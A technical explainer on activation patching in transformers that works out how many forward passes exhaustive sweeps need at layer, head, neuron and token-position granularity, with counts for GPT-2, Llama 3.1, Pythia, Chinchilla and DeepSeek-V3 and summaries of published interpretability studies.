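# How many forward passes exhaustive activation patching needs in transformers

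## What activation patching does and what one sweep consists of

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a language model produce a particular behaviour. A researcher runs the model on one prompt, replaces a single internal value with the value the same part had on a different prompt, continues the computation, and measures how much the output changes. A large change is evidence that the replaced part carries information the model uses for that behaviour. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of the algorithms that trained neural networks have learned. Activation patching is also called causal tracing or interchange intervention in some papers.

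Each replacement tests one part and takes one run of the model. Researchers who do not know in advance where to look often test every part in turn. AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum et al., 2024) puts the number of runs in the millions or billions when the parts are small and the model is large.

### The parts of a transformer that matter for the count

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own position. The model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each position. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* compares the stream to a set of lanes, one per token position, which is a useful comparison for counting.

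The lanes run through a stack of layers, and each layer has two components. The first is a set of attention heads, which move information between lanes. A head working at one position can read from that position and from earlier ones, never from later ones. The second is the MLP, which processes each position separately and consists of many hidden units, or neurons. Both components add their results to the stream. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write this as a sum:

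h(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

Here h(i, l) is the residual stream at position i after layer l, a(i, l) is what the attention heads add, and m(i, l) is what the MLP adds. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it as the next token.

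A forward pass is one run of this computation on a prompt, from input tokens to output scores. An activation is any number or vector the model computes during that pass. The examples below use GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from 2019 that researchers still favour for this kind of work because it takes little compute to run.

### One patched run, step by step

Nanda's *Attribution Patching* explains activation patching with a task that *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied in GPT-2 small. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The corrupted prompt replaces "John gave" with "Mary gave", so the right continuation becomes "John". Two prompts that differ only in one detail that changes the right answer, like these, are called a prompt pair.

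Each prompt has 15 tokens, including a special token that marks the start of the text. TransformerLens, a software library that many researchers use for patching, has a notebook called *Exploratory Analysis Demo* that lists the tokens for the same pair of prompts, but with "shops" instead of "store". The library numbers positions from 0, so the second name is at position 10 and the final "to" is at position 14. The prompts differ only at position 10.

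The metric is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". In the notebook it is +3.34 on the clean prompt and −3.20 on the corrupted one. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as the grammar requiring a person at this point, so the metric reflects only what distinguishes the two names.

Suppose the researcher wants to test the residual stream at position 10, at the start of layer 5 (the library also numbers layers from 0). The procedure takes three runs:

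1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run the model on the corrupted prompt again. Layers 0 to 4 compute what they computed before. At the start of layer 5, overwrite the vector at position 10 with the saved clean one, let layers 5 to 11 continue from there, and record the new logit difference.

The third run is the patched run. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, rescale its result so that different patches are easy to compare:

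patching effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

A value of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer. Values near the middle are ambiguous, because a patch that destroyed all information about the names would push the logit difference to 0, which scores 0.49 on this pair. Nanda warns about this case.

The notebook repeats the third step for every layer and position, averaging over eight prompts. Patching position 10 restores nearly the whole clean answer in the early layers, while patching position 14 does so in the late layers. The switch happens around layers 7 and 8, where attention heads carry the information from the second name to the end of the sentence. An exhaustive sweep, taken literally, also runs patches whose results are predictable. Patching position 10 before layer 0 just turns the corrupted prompt into the clean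 one, and patching positions 0 to 9 has no effect because the two prompts are identical up to that point.

The choice of metric does not change the number of forward passes, since one patched run produces logits for every token and the researcher can compute several metrics from them. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over the probability of the right answer, partly because probability can miss components that work against that answer.

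### Two directions

The run above copies a clean value into the corrupted run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this denoising. It tests whether the patched activation is sufficient to bring the right answer back. The reverse, noising, copies a corrupted value into the clean run and tests whether the model needs the clean value to keep its answer. Kramár and colleagues build their definition on noising:

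effect = metric(clean run with the activation at its corrupted value) − metric(clean run)

They average this over all prompt pairs and take the size of the result, ignoring its sign, as the component's contribution.

Denoising and noising the same component can give different results. Heimersheim and Nanda show why with a toy circuit in which a component C depends on two others, A and B. If C needs both, denoising A alone does not restore the output, because B still has its corrupted value, but noising A breaks it. If either one is enough for C, denoising A restores the output, and noising A has no effect because B still has its clean value. A sweep in one direction can therefore miss components that matter, and finding both kinds requires both sweeps.

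Both prompts in the name task are instances of the same task, so a researcher could just as well call the "Mary gave" version clean and the "John gave" version corrupted. Denoising with the roles swapped consists of exactly the same runs as noising with the original roles. Nanda advises using both assignments where the task allows it, because averaging them cancels GPT-2 small's built-in preference for "John", which is about 1 in the logit difference.

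### Where the method comes from

Most of the method was developed between 2020 and 2022. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2 by giving the model a sentence such as "The nurse said that" while setting one neuron to the value it takes when "man" replaces "nurse". They tested attention heads in a similar way, with longer sentences in which "he" replaces "she". Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, defined the interchange intervention, which swaps a vector inside the model BERT for the vector from another input. Testing every pair of their 2,678 examples at a single location took about 7 million runs, so they chose that location from a random sample of experiments at all 36 candidates. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021),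 in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, built the intervention into a general method for checking whether a network implements a given algorithm. Meng and colleagues then swept a grid of layers and token positions in GPT-2 XL, corrupting the subject's tokens with random noise, to locate where the model recalls facts. Wang and colleagues traced the name task to 26 attention heads with a variant called path patching, which restricts a patch to chosen connections. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the name task in GPT-2 small as its test bed, and Rogers (2025), in *Activation Patching the Residual Stream*, applies patching to the question of which of three people shares a profession with Albert Einstein.

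### Why every node needs a run of its own

A site is a place in the model that a researcher can patch, such as a layer output, a head or a neuron, regardless of token position. A node is what one patched run overwrites, either a site at one token position or a site at all positions at once. Granularity is the size of a site, from a whole layer down to a single neuron. An exhaustive sweep consists of one patched run for every node at the chosen granularity, on every prompt pair.

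The clean and corrupted runs already contain the value of every activation, but comparing these values shows only where the runs differ. Activation patching runs the model again for each node to find out which differences matter for the answer.

A single saved run is enough to estimate how much each component directly adds to the logit difference, because the final residual stream is a sum of contributions and the step from that stream to the logits is close to linear. The TransformerLens notebook starts with this analysis. Measured at the final position, GPT-2 small cannot do the task at all before layer 7, and almost all of its success comes from the attention heads in layer 9. The patching grid, however, shows that in the early layers the vector at position 10 is enough to decide the answer. That vector contributes nothing directly, since the model reads its prediction from position 14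 alone, so its whole influence passes through later heads.

Tracing that influence requires recomputing everything downstream. After a patch at position 10 before layer 5, the attention heads and MLPs of seven layers may produce new values at five positions. These changes do not scale simply with the patch, because attention weights, neurons and normalisation steps all respond non-linearly. Components can also change roles. Wang and colleagues found "backup" heads that contribute little in an ordinary run but take over copying the name when the researcher disables the heads that usually do it. A researcher could not predict this by inspecting the ordinary run. Such compensation also shrinks the effects that patching measures. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 percent of the loss.

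Patching many nodes in one run does not solve the problem either, because the run gives only their combined effect. Even if that effect exactly equaled the sum of the separate effects, the researcher could not work out from it how much each node contributed. The combined effect is sometimes close to that sum. For attention heads in their gender-bias experiments, Vig and colleagues found that the two differed by 0.7 to 11.3 percent at most.

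### The basic formula

The cost of a sweep follows from the three runs above. The clean run saves all activations at once, so it serves every node, and the corrupted run supplies a baseline that is also the same for every node. Only the patched run has to be repeated. For a sweep in one direction:

passes = pairs × (2 + nodes)

Sweeping in both directions doubles the patched runs, but the same two unpatched runs suffice, because each of them can provide both a baseline and the values to copy:

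passes = pairs × (2 + 2 × nodes)

On the example pair, the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 12 layers × 15 positions = 180 nodes. A sweep in one direction therefore takes 180 patched runs plus 2 unpatched ones, 182 in all, and sweeping in both directions takes 362. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) contains source code showing that the library's patching module works the same way. It lists every combination of layer and position, runs the model once for each, and returns a grid of layers by positions. Patching more sites adds nodes but no unpatched runs. The notebook also patches the attention output and the MLP output of every layer at every position, which raises the total for one pair in one direction to 2 + 540 = 542.

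Batching makes better use of the hardware, but the model still has to process every prompt, so the number of loop steps can understate the number of forward passes. The notebook's loop has only 180 steps, but each step processes a batch of eight prompts. These form four pairs, and each prompt serves once as clean and once as corrupted, so the notebook sweeps every pair in both directions. The formula gives 4 × (2 + 2 × 180) = 1,448 forward passes. The notebook makes eight more because it runs the same eight prompts a second time to obtain the corrupted baseline.

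Zero ablation overwrites an activation with zeros instead of a value from another prompt, so it needs one unpatched run instead of two. This makes little difference in an exhaustive sweep, because the two unpatched runs are only about 1 percent of the 182 passes in the small example, and their share shrinks as the number of nodes grows. Attribution patching saves many more passes by estimating all effects from gradients, which avoids the patched runs altogether.

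### Reference settings

The counts below use prompts of 15 tokens, like the example pair, and 1,024 tokens, the length for which Kramár and colleagues count the neuron nodes of a 70-billion-parameter model. Each length comes with either 1 or 100 prompt pairs. A single pair is enough for a first look, but its results partly reflect the particular names and wording. Published averages often use more than 100. Zhang and Nanda used 500 prompts for the name task, and Meng and colleagues used 1,000 factual statements. The formula is proportional to the number of pairs, so multiplying the count for one pair by the number of pairs gives the count for a larger sample. Unless the text says otherwise, a sweep runs in one direction, and a forward pass means one run of the model on one prompt, even if the hardware processes several prompts at once.

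## How many layers, heads and neurons there are to patch

The number of sites to patch depends on the model's dimensions and the granularity the researcher chooses. The counts below assume that each patched run overwrites a site at all token positions, so prompt length does not affect them in ordinary models. Patching each position separately would multiply the counts by the number of positions.

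### Counting sites from the model's dimensions

The number of components to patch in a standard transformer depends only on the number of layers, the number of attention heads in each layer, and the MLP width, which is the number of neurons in each layer's MLP.

layer sites = layers

head sites = layers × heads per layer

neuron sites = layers × MLP width

Developers publish these dimensions with their models. The table covers the smallest and largest versions of GPT-2, the largest Pythia model, and two of the Llama 3.1 models that Meta released in 2024. The research group EleutherAI trained the Pythia models for studying how language models work.

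| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | MLP width | Heads | Neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 3,072 | 144 | 36,864 |
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 6,400 | 1,200 | 307,200 |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 40 | 20,480 | 1,440 | 737,280 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 32 | 14,336 | 1,024 | 458,752 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 64 | 28,672 | 5,120 | 2,293,760 |

The counts do not follow model size closely. GPT-2 XL has more heads than Llama 3.1 8B, although it has only about a fifth of the parameters. Models of the same size and similar design do have similar counts. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, has 80 layers with 64 heads each. Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of both. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron nodes in Chinchilla on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Dividing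 by 1,024 gives about 2.6 million neurons, slightly more than in Llama 3.1 70B.

Because each site is a single node here, the basic formula gives these numbers of forward passes:

| Granularity | GPT-2 small, 1 pair | GPT-2 small, 100 pairs | Llama 3.1 70B, 1 pair | Llama 3.1 70B, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 14 | 1,400 | 82 | 8,200 |
| Heads | 146 | 14,600 | 5,122 | 512,200 |
| Neurons | 36,866 | 3,686,600 | 2,293,762 | 229,376,200 |

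Layer sweeps need few forward passes even for the largest model in the table. Kramár and colleagues similarly say that patching large components on short prompts is not a performance problem, so their faster methods would not help there.

Overwriting the whole residual stream after a layer, at every position, leaves nothing from the corrupted prompt. The rest of the run is then identical to the clean run, so every layer gets a patching effect of exactly 1. A layer sweep that covers all positions at once therefore has to patch only what each layer adds to the stream. Patching each layer's attention output and MLP output separately is more informative but takes twice as many patched runs, 24 for GPT-2 small and 160 for Llama 3.1 70B.

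### Why neurons multiply faster than heads and layers

Between GPT-2 small and Llama 3.1 70B, the number of layers rises about 7-fold, the number of heads 36-fold and the number of neurons 62-fold. The head and neuron counts rise faster because larger models have more layers and also more heads and neurons in each layer.

The basic measure of width is the length of the residual stream vector, which grows 10.7-fold, from 768 numbers in GPT-2 small to 8,192 in Llama 3.1 70B. The MLP width grows slightly less, 9.3-fold, because it is 4 times the length of the stream vector in GPT-2 small and 3.5 times in Llama 3.1 70B. The number of heads per layer grows only 5.3-fold, from 12 to 64, because each head works with vectors of 64 numbers in GPT-2 small and 128 in Llama 3.1 70B.

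Even the neuron count grows much more slowly than the parameter count, which rises roughly 600-fold from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 70B. Much of the increase comes from each neuron having more weights. A neuron in GPT-2 small has 768 weights that read from the residual stream and 768 that write to it. A neuron in Llama 3.1 70B has three sets of 8,192, or 16 times as many weights in total. A neuron sweep takes 62 times as many runs on the larger model, and each run takes far more compute.

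Moving to a finer granularity also increases the number of patches by a larger factor in larger models. GPT-2 small has 256 neurons for every head, and Llama 3.1 70B has 448. A researcher who can easily run a head sweep on a large model may still need several hundred times more compute to run a neuron sweep.

### Splitting a head into query, key, value and output

The head counts above treat each head as one site and patch its output, but a researcher can also patch the intermediate results that produce this output. At each position, the head computes three vectors, called the query, key and value. It compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and all earlier ones to determine how much attention each of these positions receives. The output is the average of the values at these positions, weighted by attention.

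Patching the output shows whether the head matters. Patching the query or the key shows whether the head matters because of where it attends, and patching the value shows whether it matters because of what it copies. Kramár and colleagues treat all four as separate sites. They keep the output, even though the other three determine it, because it adds information about what the head does. For example, patching the query can have almost no effect because the query is the same on both prompts.

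In older models, this choice multiplies the number of attention sites by four, to 576 in GPT-2 small, 4,800 in GPT-2 XL and 5,760 in Pythia-12B. Newer models often use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key and one value to save memory. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 key-value heads, so each key and value serves four query heads. Llama 3.1 70B also has 8 key-value heads per layer, each serving eight query heads. The count becomes:

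attention sites = layers × (2 × query heads + 2 × key-value heads)

Each query head has its own query and output, but groups of query heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 8B therefore has 32 × (64 + 16) = 2,560 sites, where 64 is the number of queries and outputs per layer and 16 is the number of keys and values. Multiplying the head count by four would give 4,096. For Llama 3.1 70B, the correct count is 11,520 rather than 20,480. Sweeps that patch only head outputs still cover 1,024 sites in the 8B model and 5,120 in the 70B model.

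Software can hide this difference. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) notes that TransformerLens gives every query head its own copy of the key and value weights, so that researchers can number heads the same way in all models. Patching one such copy in Llama 3.1 8B changes the key for one query head but not for the other three in its group. This is a valid way to test whether that head relies on the shared key, but testing whether the key matters at all requires patching all four copies together. Patching each copy separately needs the full 4,096 runs.

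### Other ways to draw the boundaries

Researchers can also choose how finely to divide the MLP. Lieberum and colleagues treated each layer's MLP as a single site, which gives Chinchilla 64 heads and 1 MLP per layer, or 5,200 sites in total. They say they did this only because they did not study the MLPs in depth, and they suggest using neurons or groups of neurons in future work.

Llama 3.1 uses gated MLPs, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers computed from the residual stream with separate sets of weights. The counts above treat the product as one site. Patching the two factors separately would double the number of neuron-level sites in Llama 3.1 70B to about 4.6 million. Researchers can also patch learned features instead of neurons, and these have their own counts.

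In the other direction, some researchers patch several consecutive layers in one run, because the effect of a single layer can be too small to see. Meng and colleagues used windows of ten layers to test the attention and MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL. If the window moves up one layer at a time, the number of runs is:

windows = layers − window size + 1

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers, so there are 39 windows of ten consecutive layers, or 48 if the researcher allows shorter windows at the two ends. Overlapping windows therefore save few runs compared with patching single layers, and researchers use them to get a stronger signal. Ten-layer blocks that do not overlap would need only five runs but would locate the effect much less precisely. Window results also cannot replace single-layer results, since Zhang and Nanda found that patching a window can produce a more pronounced peak than summing the effects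 of its layers.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Neurons are harder to count in mixture-of-experts models, which include many of the largest open models. Most layers in these models contain many small MLPs, called experts, instead of one large MLP. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores. This lets developers add parameters without adding much computation per token.

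DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. Three of its 61 layers have an ordinary MLP with 18,432 neurons. Each of the other 58 layers has 256 experts from which the router chooses 8, plus one shared expert that processes every token. Each expert has 2,048 neurons. This gives two very different counts:

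all neurons = 3 × 18,432 + 58 × 257 × 2,048 = 30,582,784

neurons active for one token = 3 × 18,432 + 58 × 9 × 2,048 = 1,124,352

DeepSeek-V3 thus has 13 times as many neurons as Llama 3.1 70B, but only half as many are active for a given token. A researcher who patches a single position needs to consider only the neurons that are active there on at least one of the two prompts. Patching all positions at once involves the neurons in every expert that received at least one token, so the number depends on prompt length, unlike in models without experts. Each token is sent to 8 routed experts per layer. A 15-token prompt therefore produces 120 selections per layer, which activate at most 120 of the 256 experts in each layer and about 14.4 million neurons in total. A 1,024-token prompt produces 8,192 selections per layer, enough to reach every expert many times.

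The other granularities are much less affected. DeepSeek-V3 has 128 attention heads per layer, or 7,808 in total, so a head sweep takes only about 1.5 times as many runs as on Llama 3.1 70B. Experts also add a new intermediate granularity. Patching them whole means 58 × 257 = 14,906 sites, plus the three ordinary MLPs.

Routing also complicates the patch itself. If the router sends a token to an expert on the clean prompt but not on the corrupted one, copying the clean value of one of that expert's neurons into the corrupted run has no effect, because the corrupted run never adds the expert's output to the residual stream. The researcher would have to patch in the expert's whole contribution or force the router to select the expert. If only the corrupted prompt uses the expert, there is no clean value to copy, but zero is a natural substitute because the expert contributed nothing to the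 clean run.

A patch can also change which experts the routers choose in later layers, and the effect measured in an ordinary patched run includes the result of any such switches. The switches can be abrupt, since a tiny change in the routers' scores can replace one expert with another. To measure how much of an effect comes from switching, a researcher can repeat the sweep with the expert choices fixed to those of the unpatched run. This doubles the number of patched runs.

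### Exhaustive sweeps on small models

Researchers have carried out head sweeps on models of every size in the table above. In an early example, Vig and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time for their influence on gender bias. They patched each head's attention weights rather than its output, so the patch changed where the head attended but not the values at those positions. Their main dataset had 87 suitable sentences for GPT-2 small, which makes 12,528 combinations of head and sentence. GPT-2 XL, with 1,200 heads and 101 sentences, has 121,200. The possible answers were phrases such as "was caring" and "was screaming", and scoring each phrase can require a separate pass. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 heads together had as much effect as patching all 144.

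In the same study, Vig and colleagues also swept over neurons, but they use "neuron" to mean a single number in a layer's output vector, not a hidden unit of the MLP. GPT-2 small has 768 such numbers per layer. Its 12 layers and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors before the first layer, give 13 × 768 = 9,984 in total, about a quarter of the number of MLP neurons. The experiment used a dataset of 2,873 sentences, so testing every unit on every sentence would take 28.7 million patched runs.

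This experiment also shows a weakness of patching very small components one at a time. In GPT-2 small, the separate effects of all units added up to 4.0 on Vig and colleagues' scale, while patching all units at once had an effect of 112.3. Patching only the 4 percent of units with the strongest individual effects matched the full effect. The individual scores were therefore good enough to find an important group of units, but they were almost no help in predicting the size of the group's effect.

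GPT-2 small is still the model on which the most thorough designs are practical. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) patched each of the model's 144 heads in both directions on 1,000 prompt pairs for the name task. By the formula for two directions, this takes 1,000 × (2 + 2 × 144) = 290,000 forward passes. They used exact patching because they wanted to study the method itself, not an approximation.

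The two directions ranked the heads differently. Head 9 in layer 9, one of the heads that copy the correct name to the output, ranked first of 144 in denoising, where it restored 2.58 of the logit difference. In noising it ranked twelfth, with an effect of 0.29. Head 5 in layer 5, which helps the model detect the repeated name, ranked second in noising and nineteenth in denoising. Across all heads, the rank correlation between the two directions was 0.51. In GPT-2 medium, which has 384 heads, it was 0.15.

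The size of this disagreement depends on the prompts. The corrupted prompts in these experiments replaced all the names with new ones. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead swapped the names already in the prompt, the correlation in GPT-2 small rose to 0.92. They prove that the disagreement for a component is small when either the component or the rest of the model changes little between the two prompts, as long as the later computation does not curve too sharply. For closely matched prompts, a researcher may get nearly the same ranking from a sweep in one direction and save almost half the passes.

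### Head sweeps on models with billions of parameters

Head sweeps on mid-sized models no longer need special resources. Wessel studied how Gemma 2-2B (208 heads), Llama 3.1 8B (1,024) and Qwen 3-4B (1,152) learn abstract rules, such as "the third token repeats the first", from examples made of arbitrary tokens. Wessel looked for three groups of heads: those that turn tokens into abstract variables, those that apply the rule to the variables, and those that retrieve the right token at the end. Each group needed a separate sweep because it required its own combination of prompt pairs and patched positions. With 200 pairs per sweep, Llama 3.1 8B needed about 3 × 200 × 1,024 = 614,400 patched runs for each number of examples in the prompt. Wessel ran the Gemma experiments on a laptop and the others on a single GPU.

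When the sweeps were repeated with different numbers of examples in the prompt, the effects of individual heads in Gemma 2-2B grew up to 8-fold between one example and ten, but mostly the same heads stayed at the top. In the groups that apply the rule and retrieve the token, at least four of the top five heads were the same from one number of examples to the next. The rankings in Qwen 3-4B were less stable. So a sweep on one prompt format can be a good guide to which heads matter in a similar format, but not to how much they matter.

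Patching whole layers and MLPs as well as individual heads adds few forward passes to a head sweep. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, investigated why models fail to count the letters in a word. They patched layer outputs, individual heads and whole MLPs at each token position, in models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the layers and MLPs add only 64 sites to the 1,024 heads. Datta and colleagues found that no heads specialised in passing on information about letters, while the MLPs in the last two layers often suppressed the correct answer.

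In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) patched every attention head in Llama 2 70B, which has 80 layers with 64 heads each. They gave the model prompts with ten examples of a simple task, such as naming the opposite of a word, but shuffled the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time, at the final token, with that head's average output over 100 prompts with correct examples, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

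With averages, each task needs 100 unpatched runs to compute them and 25 baseline runs on the corrupted prompts, instead of two unpatched runs per pair. The patched runs still make up almost all of the total, at 25 × 5,120 = 128,000 per task. In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues averaged the results over 18 tasks. With the same number of tasks, the sweep on Llama 2 70B would have taken about 2.3 million patched runs, almost exactly the number needed to patch every neuron of Llama 3.1 70B on a single prompt pair.

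The strongest head raised the probability of the right answer by 5.3 percentage points on average in GPT-J, but only by 3.7 points in Llama 2 70B. Larger models may spread a function over more heads, which would make each head harder to detect. The sweep still identified important heads. When Todd and colleagues added up the average outputs of the 100 strongest heads for each task and inserted the resulting vector into prompts without examples, accuracy across six tasks rose from 8.2 to 83.8 percent.

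*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) contains similar sweeps, with Llama 3.1 70B as its main example. It first identified the three groups of heads that Wessel later traced in smaller models, and it tested every head separately for each of the three roles. Llama 3.1 70B has 5,120 heads, so this requires at least 15,360 patched runs with one prompt pair per role.

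Lieberum and colleagues avoided a full sweep in their study of how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions. They first calculated how much each of the 5,200 heads and MLPs directly added to the score of the correct letter, averaged over 128 prompts. This step needs no patched runs. They then patched only the 45 components that made up 80 percent of the positive direct effects, which reduced the number of patched runs per pair by a factor of more than 100.

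Patching all 45 components together recovered almost all of the model's performance, so the selection worked well for finding the last steps of the computation. It was less reliable for ranking the components, because the effects Lieberum and colleagues measured by patching matched the direct effects only loosely. One head in layer 24 had a much larger patching effect than its direct effect suggested, because it mainly supplies information to later heads. Its direct effect was just large enough to place it among the 45, and this method would never have selected a head with no direct effect.

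## How token positions and prompt pairs multiply the count

After choosing which sites to patch, a researcher has to choose the token positions at which to patch them and the number of prompt pairs. Both choices multiply the number of patched runs:

passes = pairs × (2 + sites × positions)

Here, "positions" means the number of positions that get a separate run. It is 1 if each run overwrites a site at all positions at once, and the prompt length if each run overwrites it at a single position. If the prompt pairs differ in length, the researcher calculates the part in brackets for each pair and adds the results.

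### One run per site or one run per position

Patching a site at all positions at once tests whether it matters anywhere in the prompt. Zhang and Nanda did this for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 500 prompt pairs from the name task, which took 144 × 500 = 72,000 patched runs. Patching each position separately also shows where in the prompt a head matters, but it takes 15 times as many runs on the short prompt and 1,024 times as many on the long one.

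Patching positions one at a time and patching them all together can each miss effects that the other finds. If a head supplies the same information at two positions, noising either position alone may change nothing, even though noising both breaks the answer. If a head helps at one position and hurts at another, patching it at every position together may give an effect near zero. A researcher who wants both results needs, for each site, one run per position plus one run that patches all positions.

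Many researchers patch only the few positions where they expect an effect. Todd and colleagues patched heads only at the final token. For factual recall, Zhang and Nanda patched MLPs only at the last token of the subject, such as the end of "The Eiffel Tower". In the name task, the natural choices are the second name and the final token, because the residual stream carries the decisive information at those positions.

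The table gives the number of patched runs for one prompt pair.

| Model and sites | All positions at once | 2 positions | All 15 positions | All 1,024 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, layers | 12 | 24 | 180 | 12,288 |
| GPT-2 small, heads | 144 | 288 | 2,160 | 147,456 |
| GPT-2 small, neurons | 36,864 | 73,728 | 552,960 | 37,748,736 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, layers | 80 | 160 | 1,200 | 81,920 |
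| Llama 3.1 70B, heads | 5,120 | 10,240 | 76,800 | 5,242,880 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, neurons | 2,293,760 | 4,587,520 | 34,406,400 | 2,348,810,240 |

Prompt length can matter as much as model size. GPT-2 small has more neuron nodes on the long prompt than Llama 3.1 70B has on the short one. Each run on a long prompt also takes more compute, although a researcher can skip the positions that cannot affect the answer.

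Shortening the prompt is therefore an easy way to reduce the number of forward passes in a sweep. For one of their tests of factual recall, Kramár and colleagues used a seven-token prompt that gives a city and asks for its country. At that length, the 737,280 neurons of Pythia-12B make about 5.2 million nodes, compared with 755 million at 1,024 tokens.

Another way is to start with the coarse sweep, patching each head at all positions at once, and then patch only the important heads at each position separately. Nanda considers GPT-2 XL with a 100-token prompt, where patching every head at every position takes 1,200 × 100 = 120,000 runs. If 20 heads turn out to be important, starting with the coarse sweep reduces this to 1,200 + 20 × 100 = 3,200 runs. However, it would miss any head whose effects at different positions cancel out.

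### Where the figure of 2.7 billion comes from

The 2.7 billion neuron nodes that Kramár and colleagues count in Chinchilla follow from the model's dimensions. The paper that introduced the model, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), lists 80 layers and a residual stream vector of 8,192 numbers. The MLP width is four times that length, or 32,768. This reproduces the figure:

80 layers × 32,768 neurons × 1,024 positions = 2,684,354,560

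Llama 3.1 70B has the same number of layers and a stream vector of the same length, but *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its MLP width as 28,672:

80 layers × 28,672 neurons × 1,024 positions = 2,348,810,240

The whole difference comes from the MLP width, which gives Chinchilla 14 percent more neurons.

Both figures are for a single prompt pair. With 100 pairs, the neuron sweep on the long prompt takes 268 billion patched runs in Chinchilla and 235 billion in Llama 3.1 70B. On the short prompt, 100 pairs take 3.4 billion runs in Llama 3.1 70B and 55 million in GPT-2 small.

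### Why one prompt pair is not enough

Repeating a patch on the same prompt pair gives the same result, apart from tiny rounding differences. But a node's effect can vary from one pair to the next, so conclusions about a task drawn from a single pair are uncertain. Swapping the clean and corrupted prompts cancels GPT-2 small's preference for "John", but it does not show how the model handles other names or sentences.

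Some nodes matter only for particular words. Kramár and colleagues built a version of the name task from six names. Each pair uses three different names in a fixed order, which gives 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 pairs. They found a few nodes that respond to only one name. Suppose a node changes the metric by 1 when the right answer is "Jessica" and has no effect otherwise. "Jessica" is the answer in 20 of the 120 pairs, so the node's average effect is 0.17. A researcher who used a single pair would have measured either 1 or 0, and would not have seen that the effect depends on the name.

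Effects can also have opposite signs on different pairs. A node that raises the metric by 1 on half the pairs and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of zero, although it matters every time. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of effects| / sum of |effects|

The vertical bars denote absolute value. The ratio is 0 if a node's effects all have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. Kramár and colleagues report that cancellation is common.

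Averaging the sizes of the effects instead of the effects themselves avoids the cancellation and needs no extra runs, but random variation no longer averages out. If a node's effects are normally distributed around zero, their average size approaches about 0.8 standard deviations as the researcher adds pairs. Reporting both averages is therefore useful.

### Clean and corrupted prompts must line up

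A patch normally copies a value to the same position in the other run, so both prompts need the same number of tokens, with corresponding words at the same positions. If the corrupted version of the example prompt used a name that the tokenizer splits into two tokens, every later word would move one place to the right. A patch at position 12 would then replace the vector for "gave" with the vector for "the", and the measured effect would mix the change of name with the change of word. Patching all positions at once would need further rules, because the clean run would have 15 vectors to copy and the corrupted run would have 16 to overwrite.

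Zhang and Nanda therefore replace words only with related words that have the same number of tokens. Kramár and colleagues chose cities and countries whose names are single tokens. Tokenizers differ between models, so a pair whose tokens align in GPT-2 may not align in Llama 3.1. A researcher who compares models has to check the pairs in each model.

Prompts need to align only at the positions the researcher patches. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, studied two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. One of their corrupted prompts has no instruction. The prompts can differ in length because Wulff and Cangelosi patch only the module that generates the robot's movements, where positions do not correspond to words in the instruction.

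### How many pairs an average needs

Let s be the standard deviation of a node's effect between pairs. If the pairs are independent, their variances add up, so the sum of the effects has a variance of pairs × s². Dividing the sum by the number of pairs divides the variance by the square of that number, which leaves s² / pairs. The standard error, which is the typical error of the average, is the square root of this:

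standard error = s / √pairs

Halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. If a head's patching effect has a standard deviation of 0.2 between pairs, 100 pairs give a standard error of 0.02 and 400 pairs give 0.01. For a sweep of all heads in GPT-2 small at all 15 positions, going from 100 to 400 pairs raises the number of forward passes from 216,200 to 864,800.

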